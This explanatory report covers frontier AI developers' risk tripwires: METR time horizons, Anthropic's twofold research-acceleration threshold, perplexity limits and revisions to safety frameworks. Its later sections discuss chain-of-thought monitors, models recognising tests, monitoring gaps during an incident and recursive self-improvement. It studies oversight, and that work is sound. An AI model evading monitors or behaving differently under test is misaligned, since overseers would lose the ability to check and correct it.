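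This calculation uses only two points for each month, and OpenAI's staff may have given their agents harder tasks as the models improved. It also provides little evidence about reliability, because 80% success is well outside the range of the data. Extending the same curves to that level gives horizons of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. This small increase is consistent with Ramez Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work has grown far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, a forecaster who uses the 50% trend to predict when companies can leave agents unsupervised will predict too early a date.

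In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general AI capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Where people have used the trend, and what could replace it

None of the company thresholds described so far is set in hours. METR's September evaluation of Opus 5.5 focused on AI research but wasn't meant to check compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The time horizon has mostly influenced forecasts and public debate. Nguyen and Fithian say the chart helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

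Naam lists *AI 2027* among the forecasts that draw on the same idea and data. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the trend to tasks that take a person a working year of 2,000 hours. It follows METR's rule of leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours, so its forecast reaches about seven doublings beyond the data. Forecasts from the trend can also be too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra explains that the pace from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. By February, the forecasts she had made in January already seemed much too conservative to her.

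If horizons double every 129 days, adding tasks long enough to raise the limit from 16 hours to 128 would postpone saturation by about a year. METR typically has about four people attempt each task it times, so timing 30 tasks of 128 hours each would take more than 15,000 hours of skilled work, or nearly eight years for one full-time employee. By the time the results were ready, models' horizons might already have covered much of the added range.

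Longer tasks alone would not fix the other weaknesses. Nguyen and Fithian suggest checking whether the tasks represent real work, whether human time has a consistent meaning and predicts difficulty for AI, and whether equal increases mean the same thing across the scale. They warn that the relationship between time and difficulty may not hold for longer tasks. A replacement would also need people to judge some of the work, because reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) works best on tasks that software can mark.

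A tripwire would need further rules. The developer would have to specify in advance the required reliability and how to treat cheating. Each time the test changed, the developer would have to run several older models on both versions, as METR did in January, to restate the threshold on the new scale. Saturation should also be a trigger in its own right, because if a model passes most of the hardest tasks, the developer can no longer show that the model is below the threshold. Under a rule like Anthropic's for biology, the developer would then have to apply the precaution until it had a harder test.

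## AI speeding up AI research: the twofold threshold at Anthropic

If AI speeds up the research that produces new models, developers have less time to prepare after any other warning sign appears. In the invented biology quiz example, doubling the pace of research cut the developer's preparation time from six months to one. Developers therefore watch the speed of their own research, even though faster research harms nobody directly.

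Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) call this problem "adaptation lag" in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. Their paper, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking, estimates that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. When they wrote, government institutes tested models only before public release, so fast progress in models that a company kept for internal use could surprise governments. They also describe a feedback loop that they consider speculative, often called recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve the methods for building AI and their successors do so even better.

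### How Anthropic reworded its threshold

Under Anthropic's policy of October 2024, a model could reach the threshold for AI research either by being able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher or by causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, so a method that halves the computation needed for a given result doubles effective compute. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the leading models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years of growth in one year would be roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35). In March 2025 the company split the two routes into separate thresholds.

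Anthropic could use sample research tasks to test whether a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. It could also, in principle, measure the 1,000-fold increase, but that figure didn't separate AI's contribution from the effect of buying more chips.

After rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic published its first risk report, arguing that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and accepted the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much research could speed up before it was fully automated. A company could double its pace while people still did much of the work.

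The current policy covers that possibility. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, its threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings what would have been two years of progress at the baseline rate.

To judge whether its pace has doubled, Anthropic compares it with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without that help. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must also seem likely. The pace can be measured from test scores, but the other conditions need judgement about causes and the future.

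Clymer and colleagues' workshop agreed on two different thresholds. A developer reaches the first when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers would. If output is proportional to staff, this happens once AI more than doubles what each person produces. That is probably easier than doubling the pace of progress, as Anthropic's threshold requires, because progress also depends on computing power and on how long experiments take.

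To cross the workshop's second threshold, AI agents would have to be able to reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, using less than 100 times the training compute of a leading developer and help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. "Catastrophic" means enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Anthropic could double its pace long before its models could cross this threshold.

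Clymer and colleagues call their two thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so neither is a tripwire. For the first threshold, they suggest tracking how much code agents write, how long a task agents can complete, and how helpful technical staff find them. Anthropic has figures for all three, but none shows directly whether its research pace has doubled.

### From "not yet" to "around twice"

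Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. In the public version, the company said AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

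Anthropic was less definite in the private version, which METR was allowed to read. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above twofold plausible.

In September, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This is consistent with the August report, which put the speedup below two times. But the two public documents gave outsiders only an upper limit in August and a lower limit in September, which made the company's position hard to follow.

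METR then published a much more detailed study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, but did not ask to use those models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

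METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index also has no natural unit, so METR had to assume how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. If the gaps in difficulty between the hardest tasks are larger than they are on the scale, recent models have improved more than their scores show. Other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's time horizon has a similar weakness, since equal steps on its scale may not mean equal gains in ability.

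Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Only the first explanation weakens the case for a doubling.

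Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how the philosopher Toby Ord reached the same number by a different argument. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs often bring a one-off jump. In the invented example, if five of the 19 points came from a single jump, the underlying pace would be 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one.

Later models' scores can help distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting change in the rate of improvement, because after a jump, scores should go back to rising at the old rate. Anthropic had three newer internal models, which finished training between July and October, and METR thought their scores made a lasting change more likely. Outsiders who could see only released models had much weaker grounds for choosing between the two explanations.

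Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable result. It may not hold for research that depends on choosing a good question.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

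METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share.

Part of the case for AI as the cause is that other explanations don't fit well. According to Rodriguez, a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but could not explain why it lasted. The acceleration also began around the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. This timing is weak evidence, because Anthropic released new models every few months, so any acceleration would probably have started near a release. And if other factors were important in late 2025, the timing can't show that AI was the main cause then.

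The interviews give a more direct explanation. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try many more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI still helped mostly by assisting people, though staff saw early signs of it working more independently in parts of model training.

Staff also estimated their own productivity in informal emoji polls on Slack, the company's chat service. On average, those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. This was twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Developers in its 2025 trial had badly misjudged how much AI helped them.

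Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the pace of progress might only about double. Suppose that half the time needed to develop a model is spent on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on waiting for training runs that AI can't shorten. Development would then take about 54% of the old time (1/2 + 1/24), so the pace would rise by a factor of about 1.85. Even if AI made the first half infinitely fast, the pace would only double.

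Code output is also hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to infer that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming that the new code was as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. If he is right, Anthropic had probably already reached the workshop's first threshold by the summer, though it had not necessarily doubled its pace.

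The share due to AI matters because of how Anthropic words its threshold. Suppose the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would now be 1.2, so Anthropic would be moving at twice its past pace but only about 1.7 times its current pace without AI. If the policy requires double what the pace would be today without AI, the pace has to reach 2.4. But the policy requires only that automation plausibly explain "a substantial part" of the doubling, which suggests a looser reading. On that reading, METR's figures are close enough that the choice of baseline decides the result.

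### When "just under two" counts as crossed

METR published a separate review on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August risk report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. It calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

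Risk can still be low when an early-warning threshold is crossed, because the threshold is supposed to be reached before the danger. It is harder to decide how to treat an estimate of 1.97, just below the twofold threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July, so METR's "plausibly crossed" and Anthropic's "not yet" may describe much the same belief.

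Suppose an analyst's best estimate is 1.97, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.6. If the uncertainty is lognormal, the probability that the true figure is above 2 is about 46%. If the analyst also suspects, as Anthropic did, that the estimate is too high, and lowers it to 1.8, the probability falls to about 23%. In both cases, a developer that must act only if a crossing is more likely than not would not have to act, but one that must act unless it can rule out a crossing would.

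The right burden of proof depends on how bad each mistake would be. If not having a precaution when it is needed would be nine times as bad as starting it too early, the developer should act once the probability that the threshold has been crossed exceeds 10%. With the uncertainty in this example, it would act when its central estimate reached about 1.67, or about 1.4 if the measurement were half as precise.

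A rule this cautious will produce false alarms, and they could last a long time when the index's results range from 1.1 to 2.9. That would be a serious objection if the precaution were to halt all research. It is much weaker when the precaution is better security or closer monitoring of AI agents, which are useful at 1.7 times the old pace as well as at 2. For precautions like these, the developer should have to show that it is below the threshold, as Anthropic already required of itself for biology in 2025, rather than leave outside critics to prove that it has crossed. Whatever the developer concludes, it should tell the public the estimate and its range as well as the conclusion.

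Another reason for caution is that some people who follow the subject closely had expected a much smaller acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and said after METR's assessment that he had been seriously wrong. As with the virology test, models advanced faster than an informed forecast. A developer that waited until such forecasters were confident the threshold had been crossed would probably have acted too late.

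### Redactions and outside checking

In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers when a conclusion depended on something it couldn't show.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a fuller explanation from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy. He wrote that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions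 make METR's work harder to check.

The reason is plausible for some of the evidence. A description of a new training method could help a competitor, but it is harder to see how a single figure for overall acceleration would. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, and outsiders can't judge whether each redaction was necessary without seeing what it removed.

METR says the drawback is that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. Much of the hidden evidence could be read in several ways, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it, so another group of experts might have reached a different conclusion from it.

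The redactions also distort the debate that followed. Ord's objection concerns the benchmark scores, which readers can see. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, replied that these scores were the main part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic had left unredacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. That may be true, but critics can't check it. If they show that the public evidence is weak, METR can only answer that the redacted evidence is stronger.

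Outsiders can still run some checks. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to examine whether the gap between Anthropic and other developers undermined the finding. According to Rodriguez, he expected to cast doubt on the finding but ended up convinced of it. But public data don't cover the newest internal models, which were important to METR's case for a lasting acceleration.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers promptly tell their home governments about catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models used only internally. A government office or second evaluator with access to the full report might check METR's reasoning without publishing the methods. METR's access is still much better than relying on a company's unsupported claims, and without it the public would not know that Anthropic's private estimate in August was so close to two.

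### A threshold crossed by expectation

On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood in relation to its policy. That position changed within days, but Anthropic announced the change in a document for investors.

In the original prospectus for its planned public share sale, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after the fact. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

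A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements can both be true because the policy requires only that the company "observe or expect" a doubling, so it can declare the threshold met before any single model meets it.

Including expectations makes sense because observed progress is slow to show a change. Suppose the pace doubles overnight and a developer measures average progress over the previous 12 months. After three months, it would measure only 1.25 times the old pace, and after six months 1.5 times. It would measure the full doubling only after a year, when the models would have made two years of progress at the old pace. METR reduces this delay by fitting a separate trend from October 2025, but it still needs several new models to establish that trend.

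But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when, and the forecasts METR saw were redacted. METR found no sign of a shortage of computing power, data or research ideas that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, which supports Anthropic's expectation. But METR's view of these limits had changed several times during the study, and it wasn't confident it had found them all.

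By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the fuller analysis McCandlish promised had apparently not been published yet. Anthropic said in the prospectus that it was "evaluating the implications" and that further reports would follow.

The policy outlines what should happen next. Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It calls this having "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models are aligned, and internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside bug-bounty participants do. It does not promise to stop development, and earlier in the year it dropped its general pledge to pause.

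To work as a response to an early warning, some of these precautions should already be in place. Monitoring is harder to build once AI agents do much of the research, and Anthropic warned investors that it might lose track of processes that become difficult for people to understand or control. Anthropic's next report could list which planned measures are working and give dates for the rest. The company could also record its forecast of future acceleration with an outside evaluator, who could compare it with the results a year later, even if the details had to stay confidential until then.

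## Training compute and perplexity as common limits

Anthropic's twofold threshold is hard to apply to other companies because it compares Anthropic's pace with its own past. Training compute and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, are easier to apply across companies. Any developer can report them before anyone has tested what the finished model can do. Legislators have already written compute into law, and in November 2026 OpenAI proposed perplexity as a basis for limits that all the leading developers would observe.

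### Compute as a first filter

Developers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of weights a model uses for each token by the number of tokens it will be trained on, then by six. A model that uses 500 billion weights per token and is trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 3 × 10^25 operations. That is above the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act but below the 10^26 threshold in California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

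Developers know a model's training compute before training starts, so legislators could single out the largest models without testing every model or burdening small companies. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which puts the EU's threshold just below the strongest model of early 2023. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must assess and reduce any systemic risk. This is close to the role that Koessler and colleagues recommended for compute.

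Better algorithms make a compute threshold a weaker filter. If they halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 could be matched in 2026 with about 1.25 × 10^25, far below the American threshold. Budgets are also growing, so more models cross both thresholds. Efficiency is a reason to lower a compute threshold, but growing budgets are a reason to raise it if regulators want to examine only a few models.

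Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does when people use it. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, leading models have written out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and longer reasoning often gives better answers. California's law counts the operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but a model's training compute is the same whether it reasons for an hour or answers at once.

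A better model can take less compute to train. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. OpenAI had put more of its effort into the stages after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Training compute is still useful for telling a leading model from a university project, since the two differ by a factor of thousands, but it is a poor guide to which of two leading models is more dangerous.

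### What perplexity measures

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To score the model, researchers take a text it hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each token that did come next. If these probabilities are p₁ to p_N, the log-perplexity is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

and the perplexity is e^L. Developers also call L the "loss".

Suppose a model assigns the four tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The product is 0.04, and its natural logarithm is about −3.22. Dividing by four and changing the sign gives a log-perplexity of about 0.80, and exponentiating that gives a perplexity of about 2.2. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. A better model gives the right tokens higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower.

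A more efficient training method lowers perplexity without using more compute, so perplexity reflects progress that a compute threshold misses. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that a METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, called it much better than compute alone for this reason. Tenobrus wasn't sure it was exactly the right measure for pacing AI development. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural measure to set limits on.

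### Pachocki's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay published by OpenAI on 22 November 2026. The essay's figures come from a sample of OpenAI's code that the company keeps out of training. The table converts them assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most developers do. The middle column gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct tokens.

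| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive use of written reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities (a forecast) |

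On this scale, the improvement from the first ChatGPT to a model that solves open problems in mathematics is only ten percentage points.

Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities, and that later work such as reinforcement learning brings them out. Some of these abilities surprise the people who built the model, so nobody has written a test for them. Perplexity avoids this weakness of precursor tests because measuring it doesn't require a list of foreseen dangers. It has also remained useful longer than many benchmarks. The tests that suited GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4.

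Pachocki is also worried about speed. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when the 0.76 model suddenly began to solve important ones. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. AI would also help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Further limits would follow. He doesn't say where the first should be, but he expects that between 0.68 and 0.70, audits of alignment will become less reliable and models will more often recognise tests. If the limit and milestone were specified, this would be a demanding tripwire, because developers who reached the limit would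 have to stop until the milestone was met.

### The flat years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2

If perplexity is a good indicator, it should have moved when models became more capable. On Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's chart, perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, OpenAI's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose from 125.8 to 153.8. According to Epoch AI, the best models from any company have gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, OpenAI's 28-point gain is about two years of progress.

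Most of OpenAI's improvement in those years came after pretraining, particularly from teaching models to reason. One of Pachocki's caveats is that written reasoning makes a model far more capable but doesn't lower its perplexity. Epoch's figures are consistent with that, since models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year.

A perplexity tripwire would have missed some important changes. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 matched the best team of virologists on the virology test, and in July the company treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology. If Mowshowitz's reading is right, a limit of 0.80 would not have stopped either model. It would also have given OpenAI a reason to shift effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which is roughly what happened without the limit.

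Pachocki's theory allows a more favourable interpretation. If pretraining creates abilities that later work brings out, GPT-4's base model may already have had much of the ability that the reasoning models later showed. Its score of 0.91 would then have been a warning up to three years in advance. But nobody knew in 2023 how much ability could be drawn out of that model. A developer that based a limit on this theory would have to leave a margin for elicitation methods that don't exist yet, and would have no good way to choose its size.

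Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Pachocki likewise says this was "not at all clear a priori". The associations in the table were made after the abilities had appeared, like the currency-crisis model that "predicted" 1997 once its designer knew the outcome. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore a weak predictor of any particular danger. The objection is less of a problem for using a limit, because a developer that can't tell what the next improvement will bring has a good reason to prepare before making it.

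Pachocki also cautions that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. One reason is that it averages over every token, including the easy ones. Suppose a passage of computer code has nine routine tokens and one that decides whether the program works. Model A gives each routine token a probability of 0.8 and the decisive one 0.5, for a log-perplexity of 0.27. Model B gives them 0.9 and 0.3, for a log-perplexity of 0.22. B has the better score but is more likely to write a program that fails.

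### The sharp fall in 2026

OpenAI's log-perplexity started to fall faster in February 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the company's figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, treats the figures as rare evidence from inside a closed company that pretraining still brings improvements.

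Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and nearly three years at the old one. Developers who have to build better monitors before reaching 0.70 need to know which rate will continue.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, argues that the fall may be mostly due to OpenAI catching up. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply all that research and use the computing power that had built up. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but thinks METR should have included it as the baseline explanation.

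Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. If catching up explains most of the fall, the rate should slow once OpenAI has worked through its backlog, but it may not if AI's contribution keeps growing. Several more results would help distinguish a single jump from a lasting change, as with the scores of Anthropic's models.

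Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI's held-out sample is small. He also mentions a concern that the figures may not account for a change of tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer divides a text into 1,000 tokens and the new one into 900. A model that predicts the whole text equally well with either would score 0.80 with the old one and 0.89 with the new. An uncorrected change could hide real progress after GPT-4, though it wouldn't explain a sudden fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

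Epoch describes the rise in its index since September 2024 as linear. During that rise, perplexity first hardly changed and then fell steeply. The comparison is imperfect, because the index follows the best models from all companies and its benchmarks may miss abilities such as original mathematics. Still, on the evidence so far, how fast perplexity falls is a poor guide to how fast models improve on benchmarks.

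Equal steps in perplexity may not mean equal gains in ability either. Part of any text is unpredictable, so log-perplexity can't reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes about 23% of the remaining error if the floor is 0.50, but about 55% if the floor is 0.65. Pachocki expects scores to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. If he is right, evenly spaced limits would allow larger and larger leaps between them.

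### Comparing one company with another

A common perplexity limit requires a common scale, which developers don't yet have. They use different evaluation texts and train on different mixtures of data. A company that trains on more code will probably score better on OpenAI's sample, even if its model is no better at anything else. *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, a set of technical notes, points out that a developer can lower its perplexity just by changing the size of its model's vocabulary.

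Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove most of the tokenizer's effect. Choosing the text is harder. OpenAI's code is secret, so its rivals can't use it, while a public text could end up in training data. An outside evaluator could keep several private texts of different kinds, replace them regularly and run every company's base model on all of them. Mowshowitz thinks comparisons between companies can wait, because the change from one model to the next within a family matters more at first. Measuring that change would be enough to show whether a company is speeding up, but not to enforce one limit on every company.

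Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included the company's own loss curve. The curve also falls over time, and publishing it went beyond what Anthropic had disclosed in November. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, had suspected, without inside information, that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic contained such scores. Kaplan also said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures.

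Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He is more cautious about using it as a limit, and says a complete system for pacing AI would have to make up for its drawbacks. He stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. The progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 shows how much a company can gain from that stage. A common limit on perplexity would therefore have to be paired with a limit on what the finished model can do.

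### Monitorability as the condition for going further

Pachocki's milestone concerns monitorability, which is how well people can check a model's reasoning and actions. One of the main tools for this is a chain-of-thought monitor, a program that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misconduct. These monitors are useful only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to them.

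OpenAI returned to the idea in a 30 November statement by Brockman and chief executive Sam Altman. The company calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. It says the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as expecting monitorability and alignment to limit progress in the immediate term. He says society will later have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

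None of this is a working tripwire yet. Reuters noted that Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it (relayed by International Business Times in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, 2026). OpenAI's rivals would also have to agree to the same measurements and restrictions.

An evaluator could measure monitorability by having a model carry out forbidden actions in a closed environment and counting how many the monitor catches. False alarms matter too, because staff will ignore a monitor that flags everything. By the rule of three, a monitor that catches all of 60 planted violations could still miss up to 5% of such violations. Planted violations may also be easier to spot than real ones. The milestone should require companies to use the monitor in their internal tests, since OpenAI's monitoring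 was not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

The condition is also partly circular, because developers want to know whether a monitor will work on models beyond the limit but can test it only on models that haven't crossed it. If monitoring gets harder as perplexity falls, a monitor that passes at 0.76 may fail at 0.70. Developers could reduce this problem by setting limits closer together, for example 0.02 apart, and testing the monitor at each one before training further. At the rate METR measured after February 2026, models would move from one limit to the next in about seven weeks, so developers would have to finish the tests in that time or pause.

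## How tripwire definitions have been revised, and how they should be

Altman and Brockman want the common limits that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 to be adjustable as confidence in safety methods grows and people's own abilities develop, though OpenAI leaves open how anyone would enforce them. A company that relaxes a limit may have learned that it was too strict, or may find it expensive. Developers have already rewritten their own tripwires several times, often without giving outsiders enough information to tell which reason applied.

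### Who changed what

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework began in 2023 with four levels, from Low to Critical. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has only High and Critical. Mowshowitz grants in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that any decent model would be at least Medium by 2025, but argues that the lower levels gave people a useful scale for comparing models. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it wanted a sharper focus on the risks that matter most and clearer guidance on how to test for them.

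The second version also dropped persuasion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI now tracked a danger only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Mowshowitz agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but he didn't think this excused OpenAI from doing its part. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a critical level for harmful manipulation that September. OpenAI has since included manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with Californian and European law, but has not set any levels for it there.

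In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch called the 2025 version clearly better than the old one but underspecified. The new version covered misaligned models used inside the company, which the old one had barely mentioned. But it generally didn't state how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked.

OpenAI also announced that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to its post, quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

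Anthropic made its biggest change in February 2026. Under its earlier policy, the company would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Semafor reported that Anthropic replaced this binary trigger with more flexible responses, partly because of its rivals. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

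Google DeepMind's 2026 framework allows the company to make smaller and more regular changes to its alert thresholds, either loosening or tightening them.

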